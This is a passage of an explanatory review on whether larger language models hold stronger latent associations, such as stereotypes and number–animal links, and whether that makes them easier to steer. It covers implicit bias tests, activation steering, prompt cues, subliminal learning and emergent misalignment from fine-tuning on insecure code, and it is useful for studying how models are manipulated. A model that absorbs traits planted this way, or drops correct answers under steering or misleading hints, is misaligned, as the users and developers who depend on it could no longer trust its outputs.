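# Do larger language models hold stronger latent associations, and does that make them easier to steer?

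## What are latent associations, and what would it mean to steer a model with them?

A latent association in a language model is a learned link between two concepts that affects the model's internal states or output without being stated in the prompt. Social stereotypes are the best-known kind. For example, if a user asks a chatbot to write either "Julia" or "Ben" beside each word in a shuffled list, a stereotyped reply puts Julia beside the wedding words and Ben beside the office words. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, gave eight models tasks like this and found stereotypical pairings for 19 of 21 stereotypes, including those linking women with home and with the humanities. One of the eight, GPT-4, had shown little or no bias on standard benchmarks. Researchers call bias on these indirect tasks implicit bias, and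 bias in answers to direct questions about a stereotype explicit bias. Neither term here implies anything about conscious or unconscious states in a model.

Other associations have no social content. In some models, a prompt about loving a particular number changes the probability that the model names a given animal, such as the owl, as its favourite.

These links look stronger in larger models on several tests. One hypothesis is that this makes larger models easier to steer. Steering is changing a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, by any method. Steerability is how far a fixed intervention moves the behaviour from what the same model does without it.

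### From text to probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are the units in which the model handles text: words, pieces of words, digits, punctuation marks. Nearly all current models use a neural-network design known as the transformer, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe its parts in order. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and 80 in its larger sibling Llama-3.1-70B). Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds something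 to it:

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at any point is the model's internal state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, to give every token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the last step as p = softmax(W·LN(h)), where h is the final state, LN rescales it, and W is the unembedding matrix. Because the stream is a sum and the final readout is close to linear, each attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention block) and each feed-forward block makes its own direct contribution to the logits. A vector that a researcher adds at a middle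 layer becomes part of the same sum, and every later layer also takes it as input.

The numbers in these matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. Scale here means the number of parameters, which is about eight billion in Llama-3.1-8B. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set the weights in pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, they run the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights when its predictions are wrong. This produces a base model, which post-training refines for use. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. According to the same report, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size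 alone. A trend with scale is therefore not necessarily a trend with capability.

Models pick up links between words from large bodies of human writing, as Lin and Li (2025) explain in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, so a model can link women with home without a developer instructing it to. Researchers estimate these links from the similarity of vectors or from how often the words occur together.

### Geometric, behavioural and causal association

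Those two ways of estimating a link already measure different things, and there is a further one that matters more for steering.

- Two concepts have a *geometric* association if the model's vectors for them lie close together or point in similar directions.
- They have a *behavioural* association if the outputs go together, so that a prompt about one raises the probability of the other.
- They have a *causal* association if changing the internal state that carries one concept changes the output for the other.

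Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, gives good reason not to treat these as three views of one underlying strength. The experiment used 18 animals and 1,110 strings of digits. A system message told Llama that it loved a certain number, and the model then had to complete the sentence "My favorite animal is the". To measure behaviour, Velmurugan checked whether the numbers that raised an animal's score were also the numbers whose scores rose when the message named that animal instead. The geometric measure was the angle between the animal's and the number's vectors in the unembedding matrix. For the causal test, Velmurugan ran two prompts with different numbers, copied the internal state at the final position from one run into the other partway through the layers, and checked which prompt the animal scores then followed.

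The three measures changed differently between the 8-billion and the 70-billion model. The behavioural correlation fell from 0.109 to 0.085, a change too small to tell from noise. Geometric similarity became less predictive of behaviour, with its correlation falling from 0.188 to 0.108. The state copied in halfway through the layers had almost no control over the answer in the small model, but had most of the control in the large one. Its coefficient rose from 0.038 to 0.773, where 1 would be full control. Depending on the measure, the link between animals and numbers holds steady with size, matters less, or takes effect earlier. The swap measures how early in the layers the answer settles rather than how strong the link is, and two models from one family cannot establish a trend. Still, these results support the paper's warning, "Evidence for one does not establish the others".

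Being able to read a concept from a model's internal state does not mean that one can steer the model with it, though the two are often confused. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes an internal state and outputs whether some concept is present. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes on the Pythia models, an open family, at six sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and at eight stages of training. The probes were almost perfect from the first stage at every size. Xun then added each probe's own direction back into the residual stream. In 43 of 48 combinations of size and stage, this had no more effect than adding a random direction, and in four of the other five it moved the answer the wrong way. The result shows that a direction good for reading a concept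 can be a poor one for changing behaviour. Other edits might still steer these models, since this was the simplest kind, one direction at one layer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found the same gap at the level of individual features. They broke the internal states of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, into thousands of features, then listed the 100 best aligned with a truth probe and the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. The lists shared 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped the answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features aligned only with the probe flipped it on 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped it on 1 per cent. The overlap between the lists is well above chance, so alignment with the probe gives some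 indication of which features affect the answer, but a weak one.

### Three ways to steer

Activation steering changes the residual stream directly. In the most common method, which Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) use in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, researchers run the model on one set of prompts that shows a concept and another set that does not. They record the internal state at the same layer each time and average it over each set. The steering vector d is the difference between the two averages. While the model runs on a new prompt, they add m·d to its state, where m sets the strength and sign of the change. This requires access to the model's internals.

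Steering a model with cues in the prompt requires only that the model process the text. The relevant kind of steering here is implicit, meaning that the cue neither asks for the behaviour nor gives a reason for it. An unrelated list of animals before a moral question is one such cue, and Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) show in *Model Hypnosis* that many of these cues together can reverse an answer. A remark like "I think the answer is B" is among the most overt implicit cues because it names an answer, though it gives no evidence for it.

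The third route is training on selected data, which makes a lasting change to the model's weights. The two phenomena that have drawn the most attention are subliminal learning and emergent misalignment. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from seemingly unrelated data. In the standard case, which Velmurugan recounts from 2025 work by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher prompted to prefer owls produces lists of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those lists names owls as its favourite animal more often. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, produces bad behaviour well outside that task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that strengthening or weakening certain internal features makes such behaviour more or less frequent, so activation steering can also affect behaviour that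 came from training.

All three routes can affect a single behaviour. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how often a model drops a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In chat format, the Llama-3.1-8B base model seldom did so. Placing eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question raised the rate from 22 to 69 per cent on one set of questions. On another set, adding a single direction at layer 12 brought it to 87 per cent, against 78 per cent for a version that had undergone full supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, raised the rate to at least that of the fully fine-tuned version. These interventions changed how much a hint moved the output, without favouring a particular answer. The added direction also left the model less accurate than the fine-tuned version on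 questions without a hint (40 per cent correct against 79), so part of its effect may be disruption, though a random direction did not raise the rate.

### Why the unit of measurement matters

Suppose a model must answer yes or no, and p is the probability of "yes". The log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)). They equal the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", which makes them the natural unit for measuring the effect of adding something to the residual stream. The log-odds are 0 when p is 50 per cent and about 4.6 when p is 99 per cent. The table shows the effect of a 2-unit shift towards "no" from different starting points.

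| "Yes" before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 80% | 1.4 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.6 | 93% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 4.9 | 99.3% |

The push is the same in every row, but a model that starts at 50 per cent loses 38 points and looks very easy to steer, while one that starts at 99 per cent loses 6 and looks hard to steer. A study that counts only reversed answers would record no effect on the second model. Boix-Adsera and Tessler note about their own results that a model whose answer is almost certain can move a long way in log-odds without changing that answer.

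There is evidence that steering really does act in these units. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues found that log-odds moved roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering vector, so that the probability followed an S-curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Worked examples in the prompt added to the same total. Their formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering vector, N the number of examples in the prompt, b the model's starting point, and a, γ and α constants fitted to the data. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. The proportionality fails once m grows too large, and in at least one other small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

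The starting point, b, complicates comparisons across scale. If larger models start nearer to certainty on a given question, the same push in log-odds will move them by fewer percentage points, so they will look harder to steer. Log-odds, however, can make a negligible change look large. A rise from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent counts as 2.3 units, though no user would notice it. The choice of questions also matters. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) measured how far hints credited to a dog, a friend or a professor moved three models, and the shifts varied widely across pairings of question and suggested answer. Pairings that shifted a lot with the dog's hint also tended to shift a lot with the friend's, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. Two models tested on different questions could therefore seem to differ in steerability only because the questions differ.

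### The hypothesis as four claims

People tend to state the hypothesis in one breath, but it contains four claims:

1. Latent associations grow stronger with scale.
2. Those associations shape what a model writes and decides.
3. Stronger associations make a model easier to steer.
4. The result is a capability-linked vulnerability, a weakness that grows because models become more capable.

Any of the three claims could be false while the other two are true. Bai and colleagues found that larger models showed more implicit bias on the word-pairing task but no more bias in their decisions, so a stronger association does not necessarily have a larger effect on behaviour. The third claim could be true among models of equal size even if associations did not grow with scale. The direct evidence on whether larger models are easier to steer is mixed. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama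 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering vectors for refusal were less effective in larger models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the reverse in Pythia, where the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion.

The fourth claim depends least on the others. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, had fourteen models analyse simulated data on hospital mergers, with and without cues about which result would be welcome. They set out two rival expectations. Under "capability as susceptibility", a model that handles context better also responds more to hints about the desired conclusion. Under "capability as protection", a model that separates signal from noise better should ignore such hints. The models most often right under neutral conditions were often among the most easily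 swayed, which favours susceptibility. That explanation depends on sensitivity to context and doesn't require a stored link between concepts, so it could be correct even if the first three claims were all wrong.

A correlation between capability and susceptibility also would not show that one causes the other. Gupta and colleagues compared two assistants built from the same Llama-3.1-8B base, Meta's own and one trained with the open Tulu-3 pipeline. On matched questions, a misleading hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 15 to 16 percentage points less in Meta's version than in the Tulu-3 version. The two had the same size and pretraining, so the difference must come from post-training, which developers can change without making the model smaller.

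## How can an association inside a language model be measured?

Most tests of association in language models are based on the Implicit Association Test, which the psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. A participant uses two keys to sort words as quickly as possible. In one round, the left key is for flowers and pleasant words, and the right key is for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, flowers and insects swap keys. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of how much more strongly a person associates flowers than insects with pleasantness. Other versions use men's and women's names, or names common among White and Black Americans.

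Psychologists still disagree about what the difference in speed shows. The traditional reading is that it reflects an unconscious attitude. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) describe a newer view that people pick up associations from things that occur together in their surroundings, regardless of what they believe. Both readings fit the weak correlation between people's scores and the opinions they state. But people are also fairly good at predicting their own scores, which weakens the claim that the attitudes are unconscious. The test's reliability is also a concern. In *Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations*, Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues report that the parts of the test agree well with one another, but that some researchers have found less than satisfactory agreement when the same person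 takes it twice.

The newer view applies fairly easily to language models because it concerns learning from co-occurrence and doesn't require a hidden attitude. But an ordinary language model does about as much computation for an easy pairing as for a hard one, so researchers needed something other than reaction time to measure.

### Distances between word vectors

In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction time with the angle between word vectors. They used GloVe, an older system that assigns each word a single fixed vector of 300 numbers, computed from the words that occur near it in 840 billion tokens of web text. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a target word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B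 of unpleasant words, the association is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive value means that w lies nearer to the pleasant words. To compare two sets of targets, X (flowers) and Y (insects), the test computes an effect size:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

This is the embedding association test, and d is its association score. Here is a small example with invented numbers.

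| Target word | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| daisy | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| wasp | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| moth | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.10, a gap of 0.25. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.135, so d is about 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. To check whether a gap like this could be due to chance, the researchers divide the target words into two equal groups in other ways and count how often the gap is larger. Four words allow only six divisions, too few to rule out chance. The real tests used between 6 and 32 words on each side.

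Caliskan and colleagues ran ten of these tests, eight of them copies of known human results, and found the expected association every time. But d is easy to misread. It measures how cleanly two groups of words separate, relative to the spread among the words. If every s in the table rose by 0.2, the wasp and the moth would both lie nearer to the pleasant words, but d would still be 1.86. *ML-EAT* (2024) points out that the original test for age gave a large effect size of 1.21 in favour of young people's names, although the names of both young and old people were nearer to the pleasant words. Shrinking every s to a tenth of its size would also leave d unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink with it. A large d can therefore come from very small differences, which is a serious limitation when measuring the *strength* of associations.

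The effect size d also can't safely be compared with the human effect size, because d depends on variation among words and the human figure depends on variation among participants. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the study, likens the test to measuring the average association of everyone who wrote the text, with no way to see how the writers differ.

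### Why context complicates the test

GloVe has one vector for "stick", whether the word means a piece of wood or an instruction to hold on. A transformer computes a different internal state for the word in each sentence, and another at each layer, so a researcher must first choose which state to use. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, put the words from the original tests into sentences with as little content as possible, such as "This is Katie." and "There is love.", and compared one vector per sentence using the same formula for d. They averaged the word vectors for GloVe, took the state at a special token at the start of the text for BERT, an early transformer from Google, and took the state at the last token for the first GPT model, from 2018.

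The table sets their results beside those that Caliskan and colleagues list for people and for single words.

| Test | People | GloVe, words | GloVe, sentences | GPT, sentences | BERT, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| White and Black Americans' names, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
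| Men's and women's names, career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

May and colleagues conclude that the test "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence". They warn against taking the two transformers' results to mean that the models had nearly lost their social stereotypes, since nobody had trained them to avoid bias.

Other results suggest that the test was not working properly. A model that links men with mathematics rather than the arts should also link men with science rather than the arts. With GloVe, both sentence tests gave the smallest p-value the method could return, where the p-value is the probability of a gap this large arising by chance. With BERT, the p-values were 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science. With GPT, they were 0.89 and 0.0001, so each transformer appeared to hold only one half of the stereotype. May and colleagues suggest that the supposedly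 empty sentences may affect the vectors more than expected, or that the cosine may be a poor measure of similarity in these models.

Comparisons with human data have not settled whether distances between vectors measure associations in large language models. Porshnev and colleagues compared 25 language models, in 675 variants, with the response times of more than 800,000 people on the gender and career test. Many models correlated well with the human data. The large ones, from the Llama and Mistral families, differed consistently from simpler word-vector models, including in the direction of the correlation. The researchers suggest that developers may have succeeded in reducing bias. That could be right, but the results would look much the same if distances between vectors no longer reflected associations as they did in the older systems.

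Associations can also be measured with probabilities instead of distances. When BERT fills in the blank in "___ is a doctor", it gives "He" a probability of 0.615. Part of that figure reflects how common the word "he" is, so *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) introduced a score that corrects for the word's prior probability. This score is closer to what a model actually writes, but it still depends on the researcher's other choices. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues compared the available measures and found many of them incompatible. Results depended heavily on the template sentences, the word lists and, for vector-based measures, the choice of vector. They advise against using vector-based measures at all.

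### Asking the model to sort words

Developers of commercial models often keep the internal states private anyway. The prompted word association test, which Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, describe in its published form, needs only the text that a model writes. This is the sorting task with Julia and Ben, and its list draws equally on two sets of words, say seven about home and seven about the office. With N(Julia, home) for the number of home words that receive the name Julia, the score is

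score = N(Julia, home) / (all words given to Julia) + N(Ben, office) / (all words given to Ben) − 1

Suppose Julia receives 6 home words and 2 office words, and Ben receives 1 home word and 5 office words. The score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1 = 0.58. A fully stereotyped answer scores 1, a fully reversed one −1, and an even split 0.

In one answer, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" with five of seven sciences, which scored 0.43. In another, it paired "white" with all eight pleasant words and "black" with all eight unpleasant ones, which scored 1.

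The printed formula divides by the number of words each name received, but the paper's worked example divides by the length of each word list, as do Apsel and Jones when they reuse the test. The two methods give nearly the same score for the answer above (0.58 and 0.57), but very different scores for a lopsided answer. If Julia receives one home word and Ben receives every other word, the printed formula gives 1/1 + 7/13 − 1 = 0.54, a sizeable stereotype, while dividing by list length gives 1/7 + 7/7 − 1 = 0.14. If Ben receives every word, the printed formula is undefined because it divides by zero.

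This score counts the model's choices without regard to how probable each one was, so, like d, it does not measure strength. A weak preference can produce a high score if the model applies it consistently. A model that always writes its most likely answer gets the same score whether it gives "Julia" a probability of 55 per cent or 99.9 per cent after every home word. In log-odds, those preferences are 0.2 and 6.9.

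The prompted test, which measures a behavioural association, agrees only partly with the embedding test, which measures a geometric one. Neither tests for a causal association. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with distances from two OpenAI embedding models, because GPT-4's own vectors were not available. The correlation was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 after they averaged the prompts for each stereotype. In Llama3-Chat-8B, an open model, the two measures agreed on average but not from prompt to prompt. Averages over many prompts therefore seem safer to interpret than single answers.

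### Counting reasoning tokens

Reasoning models allow a closer parallel to reaction time, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer and each extra token takes computation. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) used the number of reasoning tokens as a measure of effort.

Each prompt lists the words that stand for men, women, career and family, then gives a rule. The compatible rule is to categorise men as related to career and women as related to family, and the incompatible rule is the reverse. The model then receives one name, such as Steve, and must answer "career" or "family". Because the rule determines the correct answer, the answer doesn't reflect a preference, and only the model's effort can differ. In the paper's illustration, the model uses 64 reasoning tokens to categorise Steve under the compatible rule and 192 under the incompatible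 one. Lee and Lai ran ten such tests, based on the ten in the 2017 embedding study, with 20 phrasings of each request.

Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used significantly more tokens under the incompatible rule in most of the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also used more tokens under that rule on three less sensitive topics, but used fewer on race and gender. Lee and Lai attribute this reversal to safety mechanisms that flagged or rejected sensitive associations.

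That explanation is plausible. If it is right, Claude's token count includes deliberation about whether to follow a stereotyped rule as well as any difficulty caused by an association. The other four models may likewise have used their extra tokens to check that an odd instruction was intended. Some psychologists raise a similar doubt about the human test and attribute part of the delay to the greater complexity of the incompatible round. A smaller problem is that the counts for o3-mini came only in multiples of 64, though this rounding applies to both rules.

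### Do the scores measure associations?

Scores from all these tests depend on the word lists and templates. Bai and colleagues found a strong link with negative words when the word "black" stood for the group, and a weaker one when names of African origin did. Apsel and Jones point out that "dark" and "light", which stand for skin tone in one of the tests, have pleasant and unpleasant connotations that have nothing to do with people. To reduce this dependence, Bai and colleagues varied the instructions, shuffled the words and had a language model generate further lists, for a total of 33,600 distinct prompts. This makes it unlikely that the average result is an accident of one phrasing, but it doesn't settle how large the effect is. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, Jessica argues that the size of such an effect depends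 on the population of prompts, and that there is no agreed standard for choosing that population. A comparison between models therefore needs the same prompts for both, and its result holds for those prompts.

"Implicit" is also an odd name for the prompted test. The prompt shows the words openly, uses two names that are obviously a man's and a woman's, and sets no time limit. A reader who knows the stereotype can immediately guess the test's purpose, and a capable model may be able to do the same. Bai and colleagues reply that "implicit" refers only to the indirect method, and they caution against comparing the scores with human ones. The embedding test has a similar problem, because text contains open statements of prejudice as well as incidental pairings of words, and both affect the vectors. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues for this reason that the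 test mixes explicit and implicit bias.

The reply about method is partly right, but an experiment by Apsel and Jones suggests that visibility affects the scores. They gave the prompted test to several models with reasoning on and off, using 15 stereotypes and 50 runs for each.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
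| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The row for Claude is the most telling, because it compares one model with itself. Its score fell by more than two thirds with the same weights, so the score cannot be a direct reading of associations stored in them. (The OpenAI row compares two different models, and for Llama the researchers could only ask for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt.)

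Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words that carry no stereotype. "Restore" and "provide" are neutral but tend to appear near pleasant words, while "cause" and "commit" tend to appear near unpleasant ones. The models as a group reproduced these associations without reasoning, and reasoning did not significantly change any model's score. It seems more likely that reasoning lets some models apply what they learned in training about avoiding stereotypes than that it overrides learned associations in general, which should have lowered these scores too. This is an inference from the scores, since the researchers did not analyse the reasoning. If it is correct, a low score on a social stereotype may mean either that the association is weak or that it is intact and the model has corrected for it. Neutral word pairs avoid much of this ambiguity, so they are better for testing whether associations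 grow or have effects.

It can be unclear whether a score reflects prejudice or knowledge. In the GloVe vectors, the link between an occupation and female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States, so these associations are largely accurate information about the labour market. Jessica gives the example of women and yoga, a link that most users would probably want a model to keep. A model can also encode a stereotype without tending to apply it in its output. When a prompt requires a choice between "Julia" and "Ben" after the word "wedding" and gives no other basis for choosing, the conventional pairing may be the most sensible guess about what the user wants.

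Bai and colleagues accept part of this. They do not think a model should score zero, since a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise stereotypes. They treat a high score as a reason to look further, and defend the test mainly by pointing out that GPT-4's scores were related to its choices in matched decision tasks. The distinction between prejudice and knowledge matters less for steering than for fairness, because an accurate association could be used to steer a model just as well as a false one if it affects the output. That distinction matters more when comparing models of different sizes, because a model that knew more about the world, stereotypes included, could score higher for that reason alone.

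## Do larger models show stronger associations?

Larger models often show stronger associations, but not reliably. In several families of models, the larger versions score higher on tests of social stereotypes, including some tests that don't depend on following instructions. Comparisons across families are much less consistent, and post-training can change a model's score a great deal without changing its size. There is almost no evidence on how size affects associations without social content. One exception is Velmurugan's comparison of two Llama models, which found that the behavioural link between animals and numbers was no stronger at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

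### Scores from sorting and matching tasks

The idea that associations grow with scale comes in large part from Bai and colleagues. They tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, Alpaca-7B, and Llama-2-Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. When they ordered the models approximately by size, scores on the word-pairing test tended to rise with size, and the two 7-billion-parameter models showed significantly less bias.

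They also asked the models to make decisions. In one task, the model wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. Neither the bias in these decisions nor the rate at which models refused to answer seemed related to size. However, the contrast with the word-pairing scores is weaker than it seems, because the two 7-billion-parameter models were also among the least biased in their decisions. Decisions also varied more than word pairings did, so a modest trend could easily go unnoticed among eight models.

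The order of the models by size is partly guesswork, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the sizes of their four models. Without those four, only the three Llama-2 models form a proper series, which is weak evidence for a general claim.

In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight Llama base models with published sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. To measure implicit bias, they asked each model to fill two blanks in a sentence such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family", choosing from a shuffled list of five men's and five women's names. An answer counted as stereotyped only if both blanks matched the stereotype. To measure explicit bias, they put the names of the groups into the same kind of sentence and asked how far the model agreed with it. As models and training data grew, implicit bias rose and explicit bias fell. The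 405-billion-parameter model gave stereotyped answers about 72 per cent of the time on the implicit task, but agreed with only 3 per cent of the stereotyped statements on the explicit one.

Picking two names at random would give a stereotyped answer 28 per cent of the time (5/10 × 5/9), so 72 per cent is far above chance. But the models also differed in how much text they were trained on. Meta trained the Llama-2 models on 2 trillion tokens, the two smallest models in the study on 9 trillion, and the 405-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion. Compared with Llama-2-70B, the largest model had nearly six times as many parameters and more than seven times as much training text. Zhao and colleagues report the trend for parameters and data together, so the trend can't be attributed to parameters alone.

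The base model's 3 per cent figure may partly reflect the test's format, since a base model has had no training in answering questionnaires. Zhao and colleagues separately tested the instruction-tuned version of the same 405-billion-parameter model, which agreed with 21 per cent of the statements on average, ranging from 1 per cent on race to 53 per cent on occupations. If post-training suppresses explicit bias, as it did when they trained the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models themselves, the instruction-tuned version should have agreed less often than the base model.

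They also compared six chat models with their places in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Averaged over six stereotypes, implicit scores ran from 0.50 for the lowest-ranked model, Llama-2-70B, to 0.79 for the highest, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with only one model out of order. Scores therefore tended to rise with capability, at least as users judge it. The comparison provides little evidence about scale, because the developers of four of the six models had not disclosed their sizes. Some of the results behind these averages were also weak. On race, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.27 and Llama-2-70B 0.29, about what random picks would give.

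The largest survey is *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), by Kumar, Jain and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company. They gave versions of Bai and colleagues' tests to more than 50 models. An association score of 100, the maximum, means that every test leaned towards the stereotype.

| Family | Association score by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 38.9 (7B), 61.7 (13B), 71.6 (70B) |
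| Llama 3 Instruct | 72.8 (8B), 89.5 (70B) |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 53.7 (8B), 89.5 (70B), 76.5 (405B) |
| Qwen2 Instruct | 87.7 (7B), 77.2 (72B) |
| Aya 23 | 92.6 (8B), 92.6 (35B) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.6 (9B), 12.3 (27B) |

The Llama 2 row agrees with Bai and colleagues' results for the same three models. The rest of the table is mixed. Llama 3.1's score peaks at 70 billion parameters, Qwen2's falls with size and Aya's does not change. Among the closed models, the presumably larger versions score lower. GPT-4o scores 67.3 against 92.6 for GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3 Opus scores 24.7 against 83.3 for Claude 3 Haiku.

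Some of these differences are probably due to noise or details unrelated to scale. Microsoft released two versions of Phi-3-medium with the same number of parameters, one for short texts and one for long texts. They scored 96.3 and 59.1, a gap of 37 points, which is slightly larger than the gap between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 scored exactly zero on decisions, but the scoring system gives a zero to any answer outside the two expected outcomes. Kumar and colleagues credit Gemma's design for its low bias, though refusals or unusable answers could have produced the same scores.

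Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer or larger models "do not automatically exhibit reduced bias". *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey for nearly the opposite point, that such models do not have *higher* implicit bias. Both claims are correct, because the table has examples in each direction and neither trend holds as a general rule.

### Stronger associations or better test-taking?

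A small model may score low on a sorting task because it is bad at sorting. It might lose its place in a list of fourteen words, write the same name beside all of them, or continue the list instead of labelling it. A larger model makes fewer of these mistakes, so it will score higher even if its association is no stronger. Psychologists have a similar problem when they test young children, who may know the answer but not understand the game. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) makes the general point.

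Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let c be the share of attempts in which the model does the task as intended, s its average score on those attempts, and g its average score on the others. Then

observed score = c·s + (1 − c)·g

Suppose the association is equally strong in a small and a large model, with s = 0.8 for both, but the small model does the task properly 40 per cent of the time and the large one 95 per cent. The table gives the scores we would see.

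| Test and type of failure | g | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairing, random names | 0 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Zhao and colleagues' sentences, random names | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Zhao and colleagues' sentences, unusable answers | 0 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a rise to around 0.72 could happen without any change in the association. The objection is most convincing for Zhao and colleagues' smallest models, because they are base models with no training in following instructions. It is less convincing for recent chat models such as Llama 3 8B Instruct, which reached 97.3 per cent on a word-pairing test of racial stereotypes and would be very unlikely to do so without understanding the task.

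Scores that high conceal growth in the association among large models, whereas failures at the task exaggerate it among small ones. A model at 97 per cent can barely score higher, so a larger model with a much stronger association would look about the same. Kumar and colleagues' scoring makes this worse because it records only which way an answer leans. A model that leans slightly towards the stereotype in every test scores 100, the same as one that follows it completely.

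The effect of competence reverses when a test has correct answers. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 one word at a time and two pairings to choose from. For the word "salary", the choice might be between "male and career" and "female and family" in one round, and between "male and family" and "female and career" in the other. The correct choice in both rounds is the pairing that contains "career". They subtracted each model's accuracy in the round with counter-stereotypical pairings from its accuracy in the round with stereotypical ones. The difference should be positive if the stereotype interferes with the task.

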